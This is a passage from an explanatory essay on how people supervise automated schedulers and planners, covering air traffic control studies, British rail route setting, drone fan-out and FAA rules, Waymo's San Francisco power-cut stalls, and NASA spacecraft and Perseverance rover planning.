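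In the incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude near two crossing streams of traffic. It had just begun to climb, and nobody knew whether it would continue to its home base or land somewhere closer. One controller wanted to take control of every approaching aircraft at once, but another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". Asking all the pilots to announce their intentions would flood the controllers with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave others manoeuvring freely among them. The controllers considered a general warning but could not say what the silent aircraft would do, and one eventually asked whether they had to do anything.

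The group had to decide when to step in, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each, and these decisions affected one another. Early on, the controllers did not know which aircraft would be involved, so they would have had to restrict many. If they waited, they could restrict fewer aircraft but would have to give each one more detailed instructions in less time.

An alarm that sounds when traffic passes some limit leaves the dilemma in place, because the designer must choose between an early alarm and a late one. Dekker and Woods also distinguished problems in the traffic from problems in how others are handling it. For example, two aircraft on converging paths may need no help if their pilots have already agreed who will turn. A useful assistant would therefore show that it was having increasing difficulty before it reached its limit, so that the controller could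 investigate the cause and make a small correction.

Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene either. If a controller intervenes early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention prevented a conflict or was unnecessary. Dekker and Woods suggest that controllers might gradually wait longer until a close call frightens them into acting early again.

The experiment had only six participants, who discussed a still picture of the traffic with no time limit, and the researchers chose an incident that would strain the proposed rules. The experiment therefore shows that the dilemma can occur, but not how often controllers would face it or how well they would cope after years of practice. The claim that training could not remove the dilemma is based on the structure of the problem, and the experiment did not test it. The argument is convincing as long as controllers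 have to give up time to get better evidence. More accurate predictions would make the dilemma less severe.

### Advice that matches the controller's style

If several solutions to a conflict are safe, a computer could offer the one that the controller would have chosen. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested this idea with 16 professional controllers. When the advice matched their own solution, the controllers accepted it more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

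The matching advice replayed solutions that the controllers themselves had used earlier, although they thought it came from a computer. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the project, reports that they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 24 percent.

To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a second study in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The participants first solved the same conflict four times without help, with the conflict hidden among other traffic problems. Two weeks later, they received advice based either on their own solutions or on a colleague's different but acceptable one. The table shows how often the trainees accepted the advice.

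| Advice based on | Accepted by trainees |
|---|---|
| Their own solutions | 14 of 18 |
| A colleague's solution | 12 of 18 |

This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the study could not show whether they preferred their own style. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that people think the advice is good.

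The researchers also told the experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a human controller and others from a computer. The stated source made no difference to how often the controllers accepted the suggestions. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and closer to their own style, although the solutions were the same. This group had only four or five people, so the result is at most weak evidence of bias against the computer.

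Inconsistency may explain the rejections better. Ten of the 14 participants solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one definition of "the same way", but the results depended heavily on whether that meant moving the same aircraft or putting the same aircraft in front. Seven participants always sent one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers asked participants for their preferred solution, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the opposite. A computer that copies what controllers do may therefore give advice that conflicts with what they say they want.

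Westin and colleagues suggest using matching advice mainly when a system is new. Controllers may need to use a system before they trust it, and may avoid using it until they do. Familiar advice could help them get started, and the computer could then gradually introduce better solutions. No experiment in these studies has shown that this second step works. A practical objection to personal advice is that controllers hand traffic over to one another and need to understand what the previous controller was doing.

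### A scheduler in service on British railways

Many British signallers work with an automated scheduler called Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which has been in use since the late 1980s. ARS reads the timetable, sets the signals and points for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are late. A separate safety system called the interlocking prevents either ARS or the signaller from setting conflicting routes, so a bad decision by ARS is more likely to cause a delay than a collision.

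Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced signallers at four control centres, three of them twice. Each observation lasted 90 minutes in the late afternoon, and every five seconds a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16–73% |
| Doing nothing related to signalling | 22% | 4–66% |
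| Consulting timetables and delay information | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Talking to other staff about the traffic | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Signallers mainly check whether trains are getting the right routes at the right time and in the right order. They varied how closely they watched. When waiting to intervene, they sat up with a hand on the trackball and stared at one part of the screen. At other times they leaned back and watched less closely, but they sometimes intervened immediately afterwards, which suggests they were still taking in information. No signaller left the workstation for more than about three minutes.

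A signaller can override ARS by setting a route before it does, disabling it on one section of track or turning it off completely. Signallers often use the first two methods and usually reserve the third for severe disruption. Because ARS does not show which route it will set next, the signaller has to predict the route and act first if it seems likely to be wrong. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, identified this lack of feedback as a major weakness, along with the limited ways to direct ARS and the poor timetable data it sometimes receives.

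Signallers have also complained that ARS does not do what they would have done, according to *Informed Sources* in Modern Railways. The same article cites evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that ARS's ingenious choice of routes near Paddington station could disconcert train drivers.

After the observations, signallers filled in a questionnaire about trust. They all agreed that ARS performs well when trains are running normally, but strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral. Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, but they did not rate its competence differently from those who intervened more. In laboratory studies, by contrast, competence and reliability have usually been the strongest influences on trust.

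This finding is useful because training and better displays can improve understanding, but the comparison was small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The researchers compared 19 answers across three kinds of activity and found nine significant differences, when about three could be expected by chance. Understanding may lead people to intervene less, but signallers who intervene less may also see more of what ARS does and learn to predict it. Intervention was also not simply a fixed personal habit, since one signaller behaved very differently on two apparently similar days at the same workstation.

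*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) provides stronger evidence about workload, from a simulation. Experienced signallers worked with automatic route setting (ARS), with a simpler system that sent trains along preset paths, or with no automatic routing. More automation reduced their perceived workload in both normal and disrupted conditions, and ARS produced the most consistent performance. In earlier interviews, signallers had said that ARS did not reduce their work during disruption. Both findings can be right if the simulated disruption was easier than the worst days in service. The simpler system also provided much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

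The interlocking does not protect people from every side effect of a scheduling decision. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, describes an official investigation into a level crossing near Witham in Essex. Train drivers had complained that signals near the station cleared too late, and staff responded by using a setting meant for trains that would not stop there. The signallers did not know that this kept the crossing closed for longer. The designer of ARS had also added a rule to delay the crossing's operation, without realising that the interlocking already did so. Some people got tired of waiting at the red light and crossed on their own judgement.

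### Results from newer systems

Current European work covers automated train driving as well as signalling. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) examines a system that drives the train while a driver stays in the cab. It draws on published research, expert opinion, task analysis, a simulation with several kinds of staff and a large passenger survey, and considers traffic controllers as well as drivers. It does not test AI that schedules traffic. Simulations can reveal problems in how staff share the work, and a survey can show whether passengers would accept the system, but neither can establish how punctual or safe it will be over years of ordinary service.

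An announcement that an airport or railway will use AI to manage traffic provides even less evidence. To count as a result, a trial should compare the new system with the existing one on similar traffic, and report delays, the advice that staff rejected and what happened during disruption. Reporting on disruption is particularly important because a scheduler that performs well on normal days can perform poorly when services are disrupted, as signallers said of ARS.

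## One supervisor for many vehicles

An arrival scheduler puts aircraft in order, but each aircraft still has a crew to fly it. Drones and robotaxis have no crew, so a planner that directs a group of them sends its decisions straight to the vehicles. When one person supervises the whole group, the vehicles share that person's attention, much as arriving aircraft share a runway.

### Giving tasks to a group

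A remote pilot with one drone can steer it by hand or give it a route and watch it fly. A supervisor with ten drones doesn't have time to do either for each one, so they give the group a list of tasks, such as sites to photograph, and the planner assigns each task to a drone. The table shows a small example with invented flying times.

| | To site 1 | To site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
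| Drone B | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

If A flies to site 1, its nearest site, B has to fly 12 minutes to site 2, and the two drones fly 16 minutes in total. The planner instead sends A to site 2 and B to site 1, which cuts the total to 11 minutes.

A supervisor who looks only at drone A sees it bypass the closer site and may want to redirect it there, which would save A one minute but delay B by six. To judge any one assignment, the supervisor has to understand the plan for the whole group. A fault in one drone can also change what all the others should do.

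### How many vehicles one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed it in 2003 as a measure for robots. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again.

Suppose the operator helps one vehicle and then leaves it alone. During the neglect time, the operator can help other vehicles, and the number of these is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first vehicle gives

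fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time.

With 10 minutes of neglect and 1 minute of interaction, fan-out is 11. The operator helps each vehicle for a minute in turn, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the eleventh.

This leaves the operator no spare time at all, and it assumes that every vehicle asks exactly when its turn comes. Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleagues added the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

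fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time).

An average wait of 1.5 minutes brings the example down to 1 + 10 ÷ 2.5, or 5 vehicles.

The larger formula counts a vehicle's waiting time as operator time. That is reasonable when the operator is slow to notice a request or has to work out what the vehicle was doing, because no other vehicle gets help meanwhile. It counts too much when a vehicle waits in a queue, because the operator is then busy with another one. The wait also depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict, so a designer has to measure or model the wait before using the formula.

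Neglect time also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. A company that tolerates a drone hovering uselessly for a few minutes will measure a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, than one that does not. The same drone can also have a neglect time of an hour over farmland and a few minutes near an airport.

### When requests arrive together

A simple queueing model shows how waits build up. Suppose that 10 minutes and 1 minute are averages, that both times vary randomly with an exponential distribution, and that each vehicle's requests are independent of the others'. The operator answers requests in order, and a vehicle that asks for help stays idle until it gets it. Standard queueing theory then gives these results.

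| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds |
| 9 | 73% | 1 minute 23 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds |
| 15 | 96% | 4 minutes 34 seconds |

The average wait reaches a minute and a half with nine or ten vehicles. With 11, it exceeds two minutes, even though the operator is free for about a sixth of the time. The formula's answer of five vehicles would be right only if the operator could do nothing else while a vehicle waited.

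Waits become much longer if something makes all the vehicles need the supervisor at once. If 11 vehicles need attention at the same instant, for one minute each, the last waits 10 minutes and the average wait is 5 minutes. The supervisor would do the same amount of work if the vehicles needed attention one after another, but none would have to wait.

When ten operators share 110 vehicles, any free operator can take the next request, so random bunching causes shorter waits than it does for one operator with 11 vehicles. But if all 110 vehicles need help at once, the last still waits 10 minutes. The fan-out a company measures on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to what its operators can handle during a storm, a radio network failure or a power cut.

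### Operators who ignored the scheduler

The supervisor may get requests to review new plans from the planner, in addition to requests from the vehicles. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how often the planner should send these requests. Participants supervised a simulated team of different types of uncrewed vehicles, whose software divided up the tasks. The planner prompted participants to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

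Rapid replanning gave operators a high workload and made the whole team of vehicles perform worse. Operators could ignore the planner's prompts to replan, and some did, demanding new plans more often. They increased their own workload, and their vehicles achieved less than those of operators who replanned when prompted.

The fan-out formula has no term for the time spent reviewing plans. If each review takes 10 seconds, a supervisor who reviews a plan every 30 seconds spends a third of the available time on reviews before helping any vehicle, compared with about 8 percent at one review every 120 seconds. Frequent replanning can also keep vehicles from finishing their tasks if each new plan sends them somewhere else.

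The participants decided for themselves whether to follow the planner's suggestions, so the results do not show that people should follow them. Those who followed them more often tended to have experience with video games, and those with a poor opinion of uncrewed aircraft tended to perform poorly. Skill or attitude could explain part of the difference in performance. Agreeing with the planner about when to look at a new plan is also different from accepting whatever the plan contains. Someone who approves a schedule for a whole fleet could show the same automation bias as the pilots who accepted a poor route in Layton and colleagues' experiment.

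### A planner for aircraft carrier decks

An aircraft carrier's deck is a hard scheduling problem because aircraft, vehicles and people move around in a small space. The landing strip overlaps two of the four catapults, so the crew cannot land aircraft while launching from those two, and switching between launching and landing takes time. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that MIT built for a future deck with both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

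The planner has a map of the deck, a list of aircraft waiting to land, and a timeline for each aircraft, catapult and landing strip. When something fails, the display marks it in red. For a fuel leak, it also draws a line at the time after which no schedule will work. The operator decides whether to replan.

To ask for a new plan, the operator ranks four groups by importance: aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew, and support vehicles. The operator can also mark particular aircraft as priorities and drag their tasks earlier or later. The software turns the rankings into weights and searches for the schedule with the lowest weighted total time. The schedule must respect fuel limits and the order of tasks, but it only has to match the operator's changes as closely as possible.

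The proposed schedule then appears under the current one. A diamond-shaped display has a triangle for each of the four groups, small and green if the group would do better under the new plan, large and red if worse. Nothing changes until the operator accepts the plan, so this is management by consent. When Ryan and colleagues wrote, the display did not yet warn operators that the planner had not met one of their requests, although a change was planned.

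The researchers used simulation to compare scheduling by hand with scheduling by an operator and the planner together. They ran each method 30 times in each of two scenarios. Their measures included how long the mission took and how often vehicles on deck came too close to each other.

| Scenario | What went wrong | Shorter mission | Fewer close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching aircraft | A catapult failed | By hand | By hand |
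| Landing aircraft | One aircraft leaked fuel and another had a hydraulic failure | With the planner | With the planner |

The planner did worse in the first comparison because it treated a brief catapult shutdown as permanent. A catapult shuts down whenever someone walks across a line around it. People on the deck know that the person will move on, but the planner scheduled everything without that catapult. In the landing scenario, there was only one strip to share, and the planner found a better order that saved a modest amount of time.

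The researchers made these schedules by applying nine rules of thumb drawn from interviews with naval personnel, rather than having an experienced officer plan them during the trials. This makes the comparison repeatable, but it leaves out anything experts do that they didn't mention in the interviews. The 30 runs repeated the same simulation rather than testing 30 people, so they don't show how much real planners would differ.

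Ryan and colleagues suggest that rules of thumb work well in simple cases and that algorithms help as cases get more complex. They called the launch "simple" because it needed four of the nine rules, and the landing "moderate" because it needed five. They had not yet analysed a third scenario, which needed seven. A difference of one rule is weak evidence of a trend, and the launch and landing also involved different kinds of work. An operator could have spotted the catapult mistake by noticing that the new plan left a working catapult idle, and a display that showed this would have been more useful than a better search.

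### What US rules ask of drone supervisors

The same limits apply to companies that want one person to watch many delivery drones. In the United States, section 107.35 of the aviation regulations bars one person from operating several drones at once unless the company has special permission. ASSURE (2021), a university research group that the FAA funds, explained this rule in a study of how it might change.

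In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight. For operators that need a full certificate, it proposed two supervisory jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, security and training, and flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft. Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate, according to DRONELIFE (2025), a trade publication.

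Under the proposal, a company may not give a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, according to a legal summary by Autonomy Global (2025). The proposal does not set a number of drones per person. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the FAA would decide case by case on plans to fly several drones at once. A company working under a simpler permit could have up to 100 drones for package delivery, or 25 for farming, surveying or civic work. Those limits apply to the company's whole fleet and do not determine how many coordinators share it.

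Leaving out a fixed ratio makes sense because neglect time differs so much between drones and places. The words "emergency conditions" are important because a coordinator might easily handle 20 drones on a calm day, when they need help one at a time, but not in a thunderstorm. If a storm forces all 20 to turn back and each needs a minute of the coordinator's attention, the last one waits 19 minutes, which may be longer than its battery lasts. To meet the proposed duty, a company would have to test its operation in storms as well as in calm weather, or build drones that can handle storms without help.

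In January 2026 the FAA reopened the proposed rule for comments on which aircraft must give way and how aircraft should signal their positions electronically. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on at the start of December, with a legal deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text was not public, so the supervisory jobs might still change.

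Until the rule takes effect, companies depend on individual approvals. In November 2026 the FAA allowed the company Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from the Louisiana coast to an offshore Shell platform. *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (RTTNews, 2026) describes the approval as the first waiver of its kind.

### One commander and a swarm

Armed forces have tried much higher ratios. In the final field exercise of the US defence research agency DARPA's OFFSET programme, held at an Army training site, a single commander directed a swarm of about 100 flying and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) analysed the exercise in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that a single human can. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload.

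The commander achieved a fan-out of 100, which looks impossible with the values in the earlier example, by directing robots in groups instead of attending to them one at a time. Ordering a group to surround a building takes about as much attention for 30 robots as for three. The exercise shows that one well-prepared person can manage 100 robots this way, but not that most people could, or that anyone could keep it up through a long shift with frequent overload.

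In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that their company's planning software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In their design, machine learning proposes actions and a separate set of fixed rules can block them. A person sets the goals, approves important actions and can override the system.

An automated planner may be able to coordinate more aircraft than one person can supervise. With 200 aircraft, if each needed one approval an hour and each approval took 20 seconds, the supervisor would need about 67 minutes to handle each hour's approvals. The size of a team is therefore little use for judging supervision without the number of decisions that reach the supervisor and how good those decisions are.

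### The power cut in San Francisco

The best public example of many vehicles asking for help at once comes from robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But a car could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and it waited at the junction for the answer.

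Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these employees respond when a car asks for information, rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per employee. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if all 70 employees were always busy, they could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average, so most of the driving must happen without them.

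Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops. Some stops resulted from traffic or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights, so the total does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

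The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted each stop as a separate car, because fewer than 850 robotaxis were in the area. Its other figures agree with Waymo's. It reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, just under 4 percent of 1,593.

A well-staffed service can fall behind when many cars need help at once. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, but suppose, for illustration, that 70 employees serve 829 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. If every car requests help once an hour at a random moment, the employees are busy only a tenth of the time and cars rarely wait. If all the cars request help at once, the last waits about five and a half minutes, and about 550 wait at least two minutes.

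Stopped cars also create more work. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. An employee who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend time on a car that is still blocked. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks. A network failure would be a second cause of delay across many cars, though Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests.

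The delays also affected people outside the cars. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the confirmation requests were a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked in smaller power cuts. A precaution that causes almost no trouble with a few dozen cars can block streets with hundreds, even if nothing in the cars breaks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

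That description is accurate but incomplete, because the design of the cars also mattered. Each car used management by consent and stopped at a junction to wait for an answer. If it had asked before it reached the junction, or pulled over when the answer was slow, the same queue would have done less harm.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that managers can react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. The second change is probably more useful because it removes the shared cause of the requests, whereas extra staff would only shorten the queue. But more cars will then cross dark junctions without a person's confirmation. How safe this is depends on how often employees used to say no, and Waymo has not released that figure.

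Outsiders cannot calculate the fan-out of any robotaxi service. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the worldwide numbers two weeks earlier. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Cummings, whose MIT experiments dealt with the same problem, argued after the power cut that regulators should oversee how companies use remote assistance.

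Markey's office paid particular attention to the communication delay between car and employee. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. That could matter if the employee were driving, as Tesla's remote staff can do at up to 10 miles an hour, but it makes almost no difference to a stopped car that needs an answer. A two-minute wait is 480 times as long as 250 milliseconds, so during a surge the number of free employees matters far more than where they work.

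A fast answer can also be wrong. The Senate report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Employees with a long queue and only a few seconds to view each situation are likely to make more such mistakes, so a company that measures only response time could appear to improve its service while making it less safe.

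## Planning spacecraft activities

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026), while Waymo's remote staff abroad work with a delay of a quarter of a second. A rover that stopped for instructions would wait 8 to 48 minutes, even if someone on Earth replied immediately. If it were driving into soft sand, it could get stuck before anyone saw the picture. The rover Spirit got stuck this way in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

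People therefore have to do most of their supervising before the vehicle acts. They can check the plan, limit what the vehicle may change, and test the software that makes the changes. Checking the plan becomes less useful as the vehicle gets more freedom, because it may follow a schedule that nobody on Earth has seen.

### Plans with room to move

The simplest plan gives every activity a fixed start time. A temporal constraint plan instead sets bounds on the time between events. Rina Dechter, Itay Meiri and Judea Pearl described the standard form in 1991, in which each constraint is

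minimum gap ≤ time of later event − time of earlier event ≤ maximum gap.

Suppose a rover starts taking images at minute 0 and needs 20 minutes. It then has to drive, which takes 60 to 90 minutes depending on the ground. Both activities must end by minute 120, when an orbiter passes overhead to relay data to Earth. The drive can safely start at any time between minute 20, when the imaging should end, and minute 30, which leaves 90 minutes for the slowest drive. If the imaging runs five minutes over, the rover can start driving at minute 25, whereas a plan that fixed the drive at minute 20 would have a conflict.

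Now suppose the motors need 15 minutes of heating between the imaging and the drive. The earliest possible start for the drive moves to minute 35, but the latest safe start is still minute 30, so no start is safe. The activities could take 20 + 15 + 90 = 125 minutes, five more than the rover has.

The rover might still succeed, since a drive that starts at minute 35 will finish in time if it takes 85 minutes or less. But the planner sets only the start time, and how long the drive takes depends on the terrain. Researchers call a plan controllable if the planner can meet every bound whatever the durations are. The plan with heating is not controllable because it works only for some durations.

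A planner can identify the bounds that conflict and calculate what would happen if one of them changed. The table gives four possibilities.

| Change | What the planner can calculate | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the motors during the imaging | The drive can again start between minutes 20 and 30, if the battery can supply both | Whether tomorrow's work can manage with less charge |
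| Cut the imaging to 15 minutes | The drive must start at exactly minute 30 | Which images to give up |
| Stop the drive after 85 minutes | The drive must start at exactly minute 35 and may end short of its destination | Whether stopping short is safe and still useful |
| Wait for another relay pass at minute 240 | The drive can start between minutes 35 and 150 | Whether the team can plan the next day without the data |

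The planner could also rank these options, but only if somebody had specified how much an image is worth compared with a metre of driving or an hour's delay in the data.

A team can also stop an activity that runs long from delaying a later one too much. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives an example from the Perseverance rover, in which staff set a cutoff for taking an image so that it cannot delay a drive past its last safe start time. In the example without heating, the cutoff would be minute 28 if the camera takes two minutes to put away.

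### Four ways to divide the work

NASA has tried several divisions of work between people and planners.

| System | Who sets the goals | What people check on the ground | What the vehicle may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on the Deep Space 1 probe, 1999 | The mission team | The software, before the experiment | The whole plan, including a new one after a fault |
| MAPGEN for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, from 2004 | Scientists, each day | The complete plan and the commands made from it | Little of the schedule, though it can choose its path on some drives |
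| Autonomous Sciencecraft on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, 2003–2017 | Scientists and operators, while the satellite's image analysis can add follow-up goals | The goals and the software | Which observations to make, and when |
| Perseverance's onboard planner, from 2023 | Scientists and engineers, for each plan | The activities, their time limits and weak points in the schedule | Start times, heating, sleep and whether to do optional activities |

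Remote Agent had the most freedom but flew for the shortest time. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists it as a 48-hour technology demonstration. The team gave the software goals, such as running the ion engine for a certain time, and it worked out the commands. On the second day it failed to shut down the engine when the plan required, and the team stopped the experiment.

The fault was in how parts of the program waited for each other. One part checked whether an event had happened and, if not, paused until another part sent a signal. In flight, the signal arrived in the brief gap between the check and the pause, so the first part missed it and kept waiting, and the program locked up.

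The plan was sound, so checking it could not have revealed this fault. Ground tests had missed the fault because it depended on unlikely timing. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had applied a model checker, the kind of program that Rushby used on autopilots, to another part of the software. They found an error of the same type, which the developers corrected in that part. Later in the week of the failure, the team ran a shorter experiment and met the remaining objectives.

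MAPGEN ran on the ground and could automatically plan a rover's full day, but its users seldom wanted that. Its developers, John Bresina and colleagues at NASA, explained that nobody could write down in advance everything that made a plan good. The person who made the plan also had to defend it at an approval meeting, which is hard when the software has produced the whole plan at once.

Users preferred to add a few activities at a time and move them by hand. When they dragged one activity, MAPGEN moved the others as little as it could while respecting the constraints. In the example without heating, a user could drag the drive to minute 25 but not to minute 40. Planning this way took longer than automatic planning and could miss a more efficient schedule, but users learned how the plan fitted together as they built it. They also wanted to know why an activity would not fit, but MAPGEN's explanations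 were poor. Staff used MAPGEN for years to plan both rovers' days, so they clearly found it useful, but that does not show how much better the plans were than ones made entirely by hand.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software let a satellite schedule new observations based on its own images. In May 2004 it detected heat from the lava lake of Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano, and scheduled a follow-up observation. Scientists had decided beforehand what counted as an interesting event and how important a follow-up was, and the planner could drop a less important observation to make room for it. A separate program on board checked commands against safety rules before carrying them out.

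The satellite's planner operated for more than 12 years, according to Reich and Chien. But planning is easier for a satellite than for a rover because a satellite's surroundings and activities are more predictable. A satellite can also often photograph a missed target on a later orbit, while a rover may get permanently stuck if it drives into the wrong place.

### Perseverance's planner

For more than two years after Perseverance landed in 2021, people on Earth set the times of its activities. They could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time for each activity, and the rover was often idle. On 5 October 2023, an onboard planner took over the timing (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

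If an activity ends early, the planner can start the next one or put the rover to sleep. Sleep saves a lot of energy, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake. If the day is warmer than forecast, the planner can turn on the heaters later. A drive that runs long can use time left over from other activities.

The planner shares a slow computer with other critical software, and Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times the computing power. To save time, the planner places activities one by one and never moves one it has already placed. Suppose activity A could run at 10:00 or 14:00 but B only at 10:00. If the planner puts A at 10:00, it leaves out B, although both would have fitted with A at 14:00. On some days, staff therefore have to know the order in which the planner will consider activities. This is extra work, but a planner that searched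 more widely would be slower and harder to predict. Bainbridge had proposed accepting a less efficient computer if people could follow its decisions, and here the limits of the hardware led to a similar compromise.

The planner revises the schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its planned time, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It does this about 16 times on an average Martian day, and has done it as many as 55 times in one day. Between revisions, a simpler program checks once a second whether to move an activity earlier or later. Nobody on Earth could approve each change, so people approve the activities and limits, and the rover schedules the activities within those limits.

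Ground software also adds a helper activity when an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier. The heated drive in the example, with its ten-minute window, would qualify. The helper uses extra energy because the rover has to wake up and start heating sooner.

Testers could not try every schedule the planner might produce. Tests for Earth Observing-1 had mainly run expected scenarios with varied details, but Reich and Chien say this was not enough for a rover. Most of Perseverance's tests examined one ability at a time, such as heating, waking up or responding to a fault. The team also converted plans from about 500 Martian days of real operations into the new format and ran the planner on them. It then ran three short trials on Mars before handing control to the planner. When engineers don't understand a decision, they can rerun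 the planner on Earth from the same starting conditions and trace each step.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had managed 656 Martian days, during which the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. Chien reports that no fault had forced the team to go back to fixed times. The team went back to them only around solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

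Staff can also list optional activities for the rover to do if it has enough time and energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96 percent of these, which added about 7.7 percent to its other work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 percent. Gains of this size are plausible because the old margins were large. The rover's terrain and tasks also changed after October 2023, so comparing its output before and after that date would not isolate the planner's effect.

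### Rover drives planned with Claude

The onboard planner schedules Perseverance's drives, but human rover drivers normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover can find its own way between them. On 8 and 10 December 2025, it drove 210 and 246 metres using waypoints chosen by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, describes the drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

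Claude did its planning on Earth. Engineers first gave it data and guidance from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude then examined orbital images and the slope of the terrain, looked for hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote commands in the rover's language. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with its flight software.

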